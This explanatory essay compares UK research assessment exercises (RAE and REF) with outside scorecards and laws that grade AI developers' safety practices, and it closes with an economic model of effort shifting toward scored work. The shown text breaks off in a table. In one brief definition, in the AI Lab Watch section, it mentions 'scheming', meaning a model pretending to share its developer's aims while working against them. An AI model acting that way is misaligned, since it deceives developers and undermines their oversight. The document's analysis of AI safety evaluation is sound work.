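# What research assessment exercises suggest about AI safety scorecards

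## How research assessment exercises work

A research assessment exercise is a periodic national grading of university research. The grades usually help decide how much public money each university receives. The United Kingdom began grading in 1986, probably before any other country, and many have followed. The Research on Research Institute keeps an atlas of these systems (RoRI, 2025). To count as one, a procedure must cover a whole country, judge research rather than only describe it, and assess finished work, so a committee that chooses among proposals for new projects does not qualify.

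Outside bodies now publish scorecards that grade the safety practices of the companies building the most capable AI models, and new laws hold those companies to safety policies they wrote themselves. Universities have received grades for forty years, and researchers have written extensively about how they responded. How far that research can guide expectations about AI companies depends on what the university exercises reward, and on how well researchers have separated the effects of grading from everything else that happened to universities at the same time.

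### Why Britain began

Until the mid-1980s the British government funded university research largely according to how many students each university taught. Officials assumed that every academic did research, and they treated the fifty or so universities roughly equally, though they were somewhat more generous to Oxford and Cambridge. Budget cuts ended that. In 1982 the University Grants Committee, which divided the money, tried to protect the best departments and cut some universities' funding by as much as 30 per cent, with little explanation. *Review of the Research Excellence Framework* (Arnold, Simmonds and colleagues, 2018), an evidence report that the consultancy Technopolis wrote for the government, describes the protest that followed and the committee's decision to keep treating universities unequally but to assess them first.

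In the 1986 exercise, each department submitted its five best publications from the previous five years and up to four pages on its links with industry. Subject committees ranked the departments, and the rankings guided the allocation of about 40 per cent of research funding. Universities complained that the criteria were unclear, the assessors' names were kept secret and there was no right of appeal.

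Later rounds addressed some of these complaints and tied more money to the results. In 1992, 35 former polytechnics became eligible for research money, and the funding councils that had replaced the committee began to distribute over 90 per cent of it by grade. The polytechnics had large teaching staffs, so without some adjustment a good deal of money would have moved to them from the older universities. Funding by grade rewarded good research and also, that year, helped to keep money at the older universities. The exercise was called the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE) from 1992 to 2008 and has been called the Research Excellence Framework (REF) since 2014.

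### One cycle, from submission to grade

For the REF, a university sorts its researchers among 34 subject areas, called "units of assessment", and normally makes one submission in each area where it has staff. In the last complete round, REF 2021, 157 institutions made 1,878 submissions covering the equivalent of 76,132 full-time staff, according to the *Guide to the REF results* (2022).

Each submission has three parts: outputs, impact and environment. Outputs are the research itself, mostly articles and books, but also software, patents and performances. In 2021 a department had to submit 2.5 outputs per full-time researcher, with one to five from each person. Impact is an effect outside academia, such as on a medical treatment or a law, which departments describe in written case studies. The environment part describes how the department supports research and includes figures on its research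 income and doctoral degrees. REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025), finalized in November 2026, renames all three parts and shifts some weight from outputs to environment.

| Part | What panels looked for in 2021 | Weight in 2021 | Weight in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | originality, significance, rigour | 60% | 55% |
| Impact | reach, significance | 25% | 25% |
| Environment | vitality, sustainability | 15% | 20% |

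In 2021, about 900 academics and 220 "research users" from outside universities assessed the submissions. Each subject had its own panel, and four main panels oversaw these to keep standards consistent. There were 185,594 outputs, or about 200 per academic even if each was read only once. Panel members began with calibration exercises, so that a score of three would mean roughly the same in history as in physics, and they did not judge their own university. They could use only what the university had submitted and its answers to audit queries. Auditors checked samples of the staff, the outputs, and the claims in case studies and environment statements.

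Panels give an output four stars if it is "world-leading", three if it is "internationally excellent", two if it is "recognised internationally" and one if it is "recognised nationally". Work below that is unclassified. For impact, the scale runs from "recognised but modest" to "outstanding". The REF publishes a profile for each department, showing the share of its work at each level, but does not publish grades for individuals. In 2021 the panels gave four stars to 41 per cent of the work and three stars to 43 per cent, so only about a sixth fell below three stars.

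The process is slow. Universities must submit to the next round by 24 November 2028, the results come out in December 2029, and they affect funding from the academic year 2030–31. An article published in January 2021 can count in that round, but it won't bring in funding until more than nine years after publication.

### From grade to money

Public money for university research in the UK comes in two streams. Researchers compete for project grants, and universities receive a block grant that they may spend largely as they like. The REF governs only the block grant. Each of the four UK nations has its own funding body. England's is Research England, which describes its funding method in *How we fund higher education providers*.

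The funder first splits the main part of the grant into fixed pots, by the three parts of the assessment and by four broad groups of subjects. Inside each pot, departments share the money in proportion to a number that UKRI's *Mainstream quality-related research (QR) funding technical guide* defines as follows:

weighted volume = (4 × share of work at four stars + 1 × share at three stars) × staff × subject cost weight × London weight

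Work rated two-star or lower earns nothing. The cost weight is 1.6 for laboratory and clinical subjects, 1.3 for an intermediate group and 1.0 for the rest. Universities in inner London get an extra 12 per cent and those in outer London an extra 8 per cent. For 2026–27, the main grant is £1,327 million of the £2,024 million total in "quality-related" funding. Research England (2026) left the weights unchanged.

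A hypothetical chemistry department outside London has 40 full-time researchers and, under the 2021 rules, submits 100 outputs. The panel gives four stars to 40 of them, three stars to 45 and fewer to the other 15, so the quality score is 4 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.45 = 2.05. Multiplying this score by the 40 staff and the cost weight of 1.6 gives the department 131.2 units in the funding pot for outputs. If the panel raised one article from three stars to four, the score would be 2.08 and the department would have 133.12 units, a gain of 1.92. Raising an article from two stars to three would add only 0.64 units, and raising one from one star to two would add none.

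A unit's value in pounds depends on how everyone else did, because the total funding is fixed. Kerridge estimated in *Research Professional* in 2023 that a four-star output was worth around £10,000 a year, with most worth between £5,000 and £25,000. At that rate, a three-star output brings in £2,500 a year, and the upgrade in the example is worth £7,500 a year while the results stay in use.

Impact case studies are worth far more apiece because there are so few of them. Collett (2024), in *What is the value of four star REF outputs*, calculated that a four-star case study earned about £110,000 in 2023–24 in medicine, science and engineering, and about £60,000 in the social sciences and humanities. These are middling values from a very wide range. Large departments need fewer case studies per head than small ones, so each case study covers more staff. In general engineering, the biggest submission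 earned roughly ten times as much per case study as the smallest. Collett therefore advises that a university seeking income may do better to work on outputs in departments with fewer than about 100 staff, and on case studies in larger ones.

Universities make these calculations using the funding rates from the previous exercise. Kelly (2016) complained that the funders had not revealed the funding factors before REF 2014 and then changed them dramatically once they knew the results. After the 2001 exercise, grades had risen so far that funding them in full would have cost £200 million more than planned, and the English funding council cut what the lower grades earned. Arnold and colleagues see a general problem in which grades rise faster than budgets, each good grade earns less, and funders respond by paying only for the top grades. The current formula, which Research England is reviewing,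 may change in the same way. Modelling in Times Higher Education's _‘Beware trade-offs’ of removing REF funding for 3* outputs_ (2025) suggests that paying nothing for three-star work would move about £50 million a year to the Russell Group, an association of research-intensive universities. In November 2026 Christopher Smith, the government's choice as the next head of Research England, told MPs that the link between results and funding should become simpler, according to Times Higher Education's *Incoming Research England chief eyes simpler REF-funding link* (2026).

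A new assessment round moves relatively little money between universities. Arnold and colleagues calculate that after REF 2014, the gains and losses of English universities added up to £134 million, or 8.6 per cent of quality-related funding. That sum counts each pound twice, once as a loss and once as a gain, so about 4 per cent of the money changed hands. Ten universities received just over half of the total. The change can still be large for a single university, such as Manchester, which lost more than £14 million.

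### Other ways to grade a country

Peer review is expensive, and most countries with performance-based funding rely more on indicators. An indicator is one item that an assessor scores, such as how many articles a university published or how often other researchers cited them. RoRI distinguishes four main types of national system: funding by indicators, peer review that affects funding, peer review meant to help institutions improve, and national evaluation of individual researchers. The REF is of the second type, and the three systems below are of the first and last types.

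In the 1990s, Australia put publication counts straight into its funding formula, according to *Evaluation practices and effects of indicator use* (de Rijcke and colleagues, 2016), a literature review for the English funding council. The formula recognised four types of publication and distinguished quality only by whether a work had been peer reviewed. An article in an obscure journal therefore earned as much as one in a famous journal, and universities responded by publishing more. In ten of the 21 disciplines that Laudel and Gläser studied, the four types in the formula were not the four that researchers considered most important.

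Norway also counted publications but weighted them by where they appeared. Committees of researchers sorted journals and book publishers into two levels. An article earned one point at level 1 and three at level 2, the more prestigious level. Part of each university's funding depended on its points. A journal's level applied to every article it printed, so no assessor had to read the articles.

Italy uses metrics to assess individual academics. Since 2012, academics there have needed a national qualification before they can become associate or full professors. In the sciences, a candidate normally has to reach at least two of three thresholds for the field: articles published, citations received, and the h-index (the largest number *h* such that *h* of the person's papers have at least *h* citations each). A committee then judges the candidates who pass. A shortfall is therefore attributed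 to a named person, whereas in Britain a weak paper is counted as part of a department's profile.

### Money, reputation and careers

The money from an assessment goes to the university. Research England does not expect universities to copy its formula when they divide the grant internally, so the author of a four-star article may receive none of the money it brought in.

Research assessments can affect the reputations of universities and departments without needing a budget. One of the official purposes of REF 2021 was to "establish reputational yardsticks", and the Netherlands grades its universities' research without linking the grades to funding. De Rijcke and colleagues, drawing on the work of Diana Hicks, argue that researchers respond mainly to protect their reputation and only secondarily because of the money. If so, a system that only publishes its results could change behaviour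 as much as one that allocates funding. They offer this only as a possibility, since most studies look at systems that allocate funding, but the small amount of money that changes hands after a REF gives it some support. The possibility matters a good deal for AI safety scorecards because they come with no grants.

The assessment affects individual academics through their careers. University managers hire and promote with the next REF in mind. Arnold and colleagues describe a transfer market for academics with highly rated publications, and say that those without them are moved to teaching-only contracts or threatened with a move. *The Real-Time REF Review* (Weinstein, Wilsdon and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 598 academics at four British universities. Just under one in six reported pressuring tactics, most often a hint that their role might change, and 15 per cent said they had been asked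 to change the focus of their research to suit the REF.

The same thing happens with indicators that governments designed for whole universities. In Norway and Sweden, official advice warned against using them at lower levels, but universities did so anyway. An incentive that is weak at the level of a national budget can then become strong for an individual researcher. De Rijcke and colleagues report that at one Swedish university, a single article in the right sort of journal could bring its author as much as 70,000 kronor (about €7,000) in research time and expenses.

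### Gaming and Goodhart's law

Gaming means raising a score without improving what the assessors set out to measure. There were already examples in the 1989 exercise, such as altered publication dates and exaggerated claims of authorship. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the more general observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for raising it, even if nobody cheats. A similar concern appears in a study for the English funding council after the 1992 exercise: "the process of assessment may change the behaviour being measured".

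Weinstein and colleagues use a wider definition of game-playing, which covers anything a university does beyond what the rules require in order to influence its result. Hiring a brilliant chemist the year before the deadline would count, even though the hire really does improve the department. The evaluation scholar Peter Dahler-Larsen objects to the whole vocabulary. He argues that talk of "misuse" presupposes some group of experts who know the right use of an indicator, when indicators get their meaning only from the way people use them. That seems too strong for a falsified publication date, but it has more force in the many cases where nobody ever agreed on what "research quality" was.

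### How researchers study the effects

One way to estimate the effect of research assessments is to compare research before and after they began. British research was falling behind in citations in the early 1980s but began to recover after the 1989 exercise. Arnold and colleagues think the assessments probably contributed, but they found no solid statistical evidence of it. The government graded all British universities at once, which left no ungraded group for comparison. During the same period, student numbers rose sharply, the polytechnics became universities, and British researchers wrote more papers with colleagues abroad, which tend to collect more citations. The starting date for the comparison is also uncertain, because by some accounts universities did not take the first exercise seriously.

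Researchers have drawn different conclusions from the same data on Spain. Several credited a 1989 evaluation system with the country's growing number of publications. Osuna and colleagues reexamined the case, pointed to bigger research budgets and more researchers, and found no clear effect when they tried to isolate the evaluation's influence.

Comparisons between countries with and without such systems have mostly deepened the doubt about their effect. Arnold and colleagues cite two surveys of EU member states in which almost every country improved its citation record, whether or not it had performance-based funding. Switzerland, among the strongest performers in the world, had none. Wang and Hicks searched the publication figures of a handful of countries for sudden breaks. They found one in Britain, at the time of the second exercise, and none afterwards. In Australia the break came before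 the new funding system, when the government was expanding the universities and had begun to make them report their publications.

Surveys and interviews show what people in universities believe the assessment does to them. University managers, who use the REF as a tool, tend to speak well of it, while the academics being assessed tend not to. Weinstein and colleagues found that academics' views were moderately negative on average, which is milder than the public debate suggests, but they surveyed only four universities and doubt how far the results generalise. Another limit is that managers and academics can give different accounts of the same universities. None of the 21 managers they interviewed was confident that the REF was driving people to do different research, yet 15 per cent of the academics surveyed said they had been asked to do so. Close observation can reveal effects that neither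 group would think to report. Rushforth and de Rijcke found that researchers in Dutch biomedical laboratories used a journal's prestige score to decide whom to work with and how much longer to spend gathering data. Studies of this kind show how an indicator affects daily work, but not how often.

De Rijcke and colleagues conclude that separating the influence of an evaluation procedure from other social changes is "quite challenging, if not virtually impossible". That looks right for broad outcomes such as the quality of a nation's science, but narrower questions are easier to test. Linda Butler could compare Australian universities with Australian research bodies outside the publication formula, which were close to a control group. And because Britain has rewritten its rules several times, Henk Moed could check whether publication patterns before each deadline shifted towards quantity when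 the exercise rewarded quantity and towards quality when it rewarded quality. Rising budgets or growing student numbers would be unlikely to produce a pattern that changed direction whenever the rules did.

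## How AI safety scorecards and compliance indices reach their results

In a scorecard, an outside body grades several AI developers on their safety practices and publishes the results. A compliance index is narrower and measures how far a developer meets a law, a code or a set of commitments. Two nonprofits each run one of the four best-known examples, a group of university researchers runs another, and one person ran the fourth from his own website.

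AI safety raters find their own evidence and grade companies that never agreed to take part, whereas a REF panel may use almost nothing beyond what a university chooses to submit. The raters rely most on the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, many of the leading companies promised governments that they would publish one, and twelve had done so by late 2025.

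### Who scores, and from what evidence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, probably publishes the grades that newspapers report most often. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. For each of 37 indicators, the institute's staff wrote up what the companies had published, what journalists had uncovered and how the companies' main models performed on safety tests. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. On 3 June 2026, seven outside reviewers, most of them professors of computer science or specialists in AI governance, received this material to grade. The grades came out in early July, whereas REF panels will have about a year for their assessments. The staff could not check what companies reported and assumed that official documents were truthful. The grades also don't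 cover practices that companies keep to themselves.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, assesses only companies' safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the twelve published frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored three of the four parts of the assessment, another scored the fourth, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. They ignored everything a company had written elsewhere, including its reports on particular models, because a framework commits a company to future conduct while a report may describe something it did once, and because they wanted to avoid favouring companies that publish a lot. They gave credit for a commitment if it was in the document, whether or not the process it described was any good.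 Some of the frameworks have since changed. For example, they scored Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on what they disclose. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which other products are built. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 13 companies against 100 items, such as whether a company had disclosed the energy it used in training or its policy on protecting whistleblowers. Seven companies wrote their own reports. The FMTI team compiled reports for the other six, using an AI agent to help with the search. Two team members scored every item separately. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion.

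The team then sent each company its draft scores and allowed a week for a first response, and many companies went on to exchange emails and hold meetings with the scorers. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 items, and scores rose by 9.71 points, nearly a quarter of the final average of 40.69. A small part of the rise came from the team making its own standards more consistent. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. In the REF, a university department can answer an audit query, but it doesn't get to see a draft grade and respond with better evidence. The exchanges with companies are arguably a success for an index that exists to get information published, but they also make a company's score depend on how much staff time it gives to the index, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

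AI Lab Watch (2025) was the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who launched it without funding or affiliation (*Introducing AI Lab Watch*). He listed actions that companies could take to prevent an AI catastrophe, gathered public information on what seven companies were doing, and scored them. The last update was in September 2025.

The four raters are less independent than they look. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and the evidence for them, from SaferAI. It took much of its list of published safety research from AI Lab Watch. Two of the benchmarks it uses to assess current harms come from the Stanford centre behind the FMTI. When two of these raters agree about a company, they may be relying on the same evidence.

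### From items to a total

The FMTI has the simplest arithmetic. Each satisfied item earns one point, for a total out of 100. Topics with more items therefore count for more. Twelve items concern how a company acquired its training data, and one concerns whistleblowers. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several items stricter that year, which complicates comparisons with earlier years.

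Stelling and colleagues use 65 criteria, grouped into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Within each part, they weight the criteria by how much they think each matters. A company scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). They publish a description of each level and the quotation and reasoning behind each of their 780 scores, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

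AI Lab Watch also used fixed weights. Stein-Perlman gave 27 per cent to risk assessment, 21 per cent to preventing "scheming" (a model pretending to share its developer's aims while working against them), 14 per cent to boosting safety research, and the rest to four smaller categories. In July 2025 Anthropic came first with 27 per cent overall. It scored 44 per cent on risk assessment, which added 11.9 points (0.27 × 44) to its total, and 68 per cent on research, which added 9.5 (0.14 × 68). Together these made up nearly four-fifths of its total.

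Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" on the site, and in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers". When a reader asked why he had then included so many, he replied that they were much better than nothing and conveyed a lot of real information. Another reader asked what a score of 37 per cent was supposed to mean. The objection has some force, because a total given to the nearest percentage point looks more exact than the judgments behind it. But without the numbers, visitors would have had a lot of prose to read and little idea of where the companies differed.

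The Future of Life Institute sets no weights within a domain, its name for a group of indicators. A reviewer reads the evidence on, say, the ten indicators for information sharing and gives each company one letter for the whole domain, leaning on whichever indicators seem most important. The institute converts the letters into numbers on the scale that American universities use for students, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the domains:

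overall score = (sum of the six domain scores) ÷ 6

Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so an indicator counts for more in a domain with few indicators than in one with many. The weights below assume that reviewers treated all the indicators within a domain equally, though they didn't have to.

| Domain | Indicators | Weight of each indicator | Best grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | 2.8% | C+ |
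| Current harms | 9 | 1.9% | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 4.2% | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | 4.2% | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | 4.2% | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | 1.7% | B+ |

Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. On this assumption, they make up an eighth of the total, while the three indicators on a company's own testing for dangerous capabilities make up a twelfth. The reviewers may well have corrected for this, but nobody outside the panel can tell, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes only the averages.

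Two of the information-sharing indicators give companies credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a statement it organised in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company could run a careful safety programme and still decline to sign, so the grade for safety practice partly measures agreement with the institute. The effect is small, as the two indicators together account for about 3 per cent of the total.

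### Letter grades and their boundaries

Anthropic came first in July 2026, and no company scored above a C+. The weakest domain was existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. The table's last column shows the letter each company would have received if the institute had rounded its score to the nearest letter value.

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest letter |
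|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The published grades are all consistent with rounding down. A C+ is worth 2.3 and a B- is worth 2.7, so a company that scores 2.66 gets a C+. The domain grades seem to be rounded down too, which is why readers can't reproduce OpenAI's total from its six published domain letters. Those letters average 2.10, while the institute calculated 2.28 from the unrounded scores.

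Rounding down is an ordinary convention, but it changed how many companies were reported as failing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that three companies had failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe, and the institute lists the same result among its key findings. If grades had been rounded to the nearest letter, only Mistral would have failed.

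A small difference in score can change a company's grade. In the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31 and received a C+, up from 2.28 and a C in July. Google DeepMind's score changed more than twice as much over the same period, falling from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C because it was still just above the required 2.0.

A change of 0.03 is too small to be evidence about OpenAI's conduct. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given OpenAI a C+ instead of a C, the domain score would have risen by 0.3 ÷ 7, or about 0.04, and the overall score by a sixth of that, or about 0.007. Three such changes would have been enough to restore the C+. Between the two editions, two reviewers also left the panel, another joined, and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use of AI. The July report's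 scorecard gives OpenAI a C, but its results chapter describes the same 2.28 as a C+.

The REF has boundaries too, but a department submits dozens of outputs, so one borderline decision changes its total only slightly. The same is true of the institute's underlying score. But the institute then converts that score into a letter grade, so a small difference near a boundary can change the headline result.

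### What the industry has already put in writing

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks from 34 per cent for Anthropic down to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. OpenAI came second with 33 per cent and the Emirati company G42 third with 24 per cent. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. No company reached 50 per cent in any of the four parts.

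These figures look dismal, but the yardstick is what a mature high-risk industry would do, and the study calls it aspirational. To show what is feasible now, it also calculates a "peer ceiling". For every criterion it takes the best score that any of the twelve companies achieved, and then applies the usual weights:

company's score = sum of (weight × that company's score on each criterion)

peer ceiling = sum of (weight × the best score on each criterion by any company)

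With two equally weighted criteria, a company that scored 75 and 0 would have a total of 37.5, and one that scored 10 and 50 would have a total of 30. The peer ceiling would be the average of the highest scores on each criterion, 75 and 50, which is 62.5. For the actual 65 criteria, the ceiling is 54 per cent, three times the median company's total.

The gap is widest in risk governance, where the ceiling is 75 per cent and the median is 20 per cent. Anthropic, for example, scored 75 per cent for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored nothing. Seven of the twelve companies scored nothing for involving internal auditors. Other industries have had such arrangements for decades, so a company that wants them has examples to copy. The ceiling in risk analysis is only 39 per cent because there is less to copy. Every company scored below 25 per cent for stating how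 much risk it will accept.

The peer ceiling is good evidence against the excuse that a particular commitment is impractical, since some competitor has already made it. It is weaker evidence that one company could make all of them at once, because no company has tried. The figure is probably also a little high, because any scorer is sometimes too generous and sometimes too harsh, and taking the highest of twelve scores tends to select the generous ones. Even so, 46 per cent of the available points were not earned by anything the companies had written down.

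### Why raters disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

SaferAI put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21 per cent to 20. AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind ahead in July 2025, by 21 per cent to 5. The Future of Life Institute also ranks Google DeepMind higher, with 2.01 against 1.32, and so does the FMTI, which scores Google, Google DeepMind's parent company.

The raters disagree mostly because they look at different things. Meta's framework sets out concrete scenarios of how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and describes monitoring after release in some detail. Google DeepMind's uses more phrases like "if deemed necessary", which Stelling and colleagues mark down. AI Lab Watch scored what the companies did. It gave Google DeepMind 29 per cent for risk assessment and Meta 1 per cent, and that category alone accounts for nearly half the gap between their total scores. Meta scored zero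 in four of the seven categories, and most of its total came from published research. Someone who wants to know what Meta has promised and someone who wants to know how Meta tests its models could each find one rating useful and the other misleading.

The size of the gaps matters more than the reversed order. Meta's lead in the SaferAI study is less than one percentage point before rounding. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, moving one from 25 to 50 per cent would shift a company's total by about 0.4 points, so judging two or three criteria differently could have put Google DeepMind in front. The two companies were therefore roughly level on written policies but far apart on practice.

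Differences in subject matter don't explain everything, though. The Future of Life Institute grades safety frameworks as a separate domain, under headings taken from SaferAI. If the raters differed only in what they measured, Google DeepMind and Meta should have come out level there as well. In December 2025, the institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+. By July 2026, after both companies had updated their frameworks, the grades were C and C-. The earlier gap suggests that experts can read similar documents under the same headings and still disagree about how good they are.

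REF panels presumably disagree as much as the AI raters do, but they settle their differences in private and publish one result, which then determines funding. No such authority reconciles the AI scorecards, so readers can see them contradict one another. This is uncomfortable for the raters but gives readers some idea of how uncertain the grades are.

### What the laws check

Three American states and the European Union now have rules that refer to safety frameworks, but none of these rules produces a score. Regulators check whether a company has met a requirement, so a company gains nothing in law by going well beyond it. A university, by contrast, does gain from raising an article from three stars to four.

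California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their models, including those used only internally, and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what would count as a violation remains legally unclear. The developer therefore writes part of the standard against which the state will judge it. In Britain's research assessment, the funding bodies write the criteria, and universities can influence what four stars means only by taking part in a consultation.

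New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any developer the act covers.

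Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks. Its SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this requirement as a first among the states. An auditor with access to a company's internal records could test claims that the people compiling scorecards have to take on trust. How much the audits help will depend on who chooses the auditors and what they can see.

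The EU AI Act imposes legal obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", and developers can show that they meet them by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria for managing risk, so they have less freedom than in California to decide what the document covers. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the American fines, this maximum rises with the size of the company.

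The scorecards and the laws have started to overlap. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a summary of the relevant provisions of the EU Code and the three state laws for reference, but lets them grade as they see fit. It also awards credit for signing the Code, which makes that indicator a very small compliance index. Stelling and colleagues point out that their criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions and suggest mapping one onto the other, which would come closer to a full compliance index.

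### What depends on a grade

A British university can estimate how much money a grade brings in, such as about £10,000 a year for a four-star article. Scores on these four instruments don't earn or cost AI companies any money. Fines under the new laws depend on what a company did or failed to do, so a company with an F from the Future of Life Institute may owe nothing.

The Future of Life Institute relies on shame and comparison. Its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) argues that commercial competition rewards profit over safety, and that publishing comparable grades creates "reputational pressure" in the other direction. Diana Hicks and others believe this kind of pressure drives much of the response to research assessment, but in Britain it has always operated alongside funding, so it is hard to know how strong it would be alone. AI scorecards come close to testing reputational pressure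 without funding.

The FMTI's findings so far give the idea only modest support. Five of the companies it scored in 2025 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five landed in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid coming near the bottom but see little benefit in coming near the top. If so, the index gives companies some reason to avoid an embarrassing score but very little reason to improve on a mediocre one. Scores ranged from 14 to 95, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes from this that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to care about it, and less on industry-wide incentives.

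Customers may supply some of the missing incentive. The three companies with the highest FMTI scores, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which have reason to ask where a model's training data came from before they build on it. But such companies might instead score well because they have less to hide, and a comparison of 13 companies can't separate the two explanations.

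Scorecards can also begin to affect companies later, when legislators borrow from them. Wan and colleagues report that the first edition of the FMTI, in 2023, contributed to the transparency requirements of the EU AI Act and to a bill in the US Congress. A company that ignores a scorecard item because it has no consequences may be legally required to meet it a few years later.

In universities, the assessment became a strong incentive for individuals once managers used it to decide whom to hire and promote. All four AI instruments grade whole companies rather than individuals, though employees and potential recruits may still care about a company's grade. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public assessment most when their reputation affects recruitment or their relations with regulators.

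## Why effort moves to the work that is scored

A company that wants a better safety grade can do more safety work, or it can move people from unscored safety work to scored safety work. Moving people is usually cheaper. Every scorecard leaves out some safety work, so a company's score can rise while its unscored work gets worse.

British universities face a similar choice. The REF grades research but not teaching, though many academics do both. Economists have a standard model of this problem, which helps separate cases where shifting effort to scored work does real harm from cases where scoring is still worth it.

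### Rewarding what an employer can measure

Around 1990, Americans were arguing over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built a model in which both sides could be right.

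In the model, an employer wants several kinds of work from one worker but can measure only some of them. The worker has limited attention, so effort on one task makes effort on the others more costly. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. A larger bonus makes the worker try harder, but it also draws attention away from everything the employer can't measure. If the measurements are perfectly accurate, the best bonus for an extra unit of measured work is:

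best bonus = value of measured work − (displacement × value of unmeasured work)

Displacement is the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose an extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour of teaching students to think, and an hour of teaching them to think is worth twice as much as an hour on basic skills. The best bonus for test scores is then zero, however accurate the tests are. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, displacement is negative and the bonus should be larger than the measured work alone would justify.

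Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result concerns a builder renovating a house. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume that the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured part, and that the builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how it is divided. On a fixed wage, the builder divides the time as the owner asks. Any bonus for speed, however small, gives the builder a reason to put all the time into speed, so the best contract has no bonus.

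The theory fits some facts about how firms pay people. Anderson and Schmittlein found that electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent representatives, when they had trouble measuring each person's sales.

Unlike the builder, AI developers receive no wage from whoever rates them, and they have their own reasons to do safety work that nobody scores, such as avoiding disasters and lawsuits. A tiny bonus moves all of the builder's time to the scored work only because the builder has no such reasons. How far a scorecard moves a company's effort therefore depends on how much the company wants the grade compared with how much it cares about the unscored work.

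### A developer with 100 units of effort

Imagine a developer that divides 100 units of effort between scored work, *s*, and unscored work, *u*. Both kinds matter equally, and each extra unit helps less than the one before:

true safety = √s + √u

If the developer cares only about true safety, it does best by splitting its effort 50/50, which gives √50 + √50 = 14.1. Now suppose a rater publishes √s as the developer's score, and the developer values the score as much as it values that part of safety itself. The scored part then counts twice:

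what the developer maximises = √s + √u + √s = 2√s + √u

The developer moves effort into scored work until one more unit would add the same amount whether it went to scored or unscored work. This happens when 1/√s = 1/(2√u), or s = 4u, so the developer puts 80 units into scored work and 20 into unscored work. The scored part rises by 26 per cent, from 7.1 to 8.9, which a rater who saw only that part would report as a big improvement. But the unscored part falls from 7.1 to 4.5, and true safety falls by 5 per cent, to 13.4.

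| What the developer does | Scored effort | Unscored effort | √s + √u | Smaller of s and u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 50 |
| Gives the score a tenth of the weight | 55 | 45 | 14.1 | 45 |
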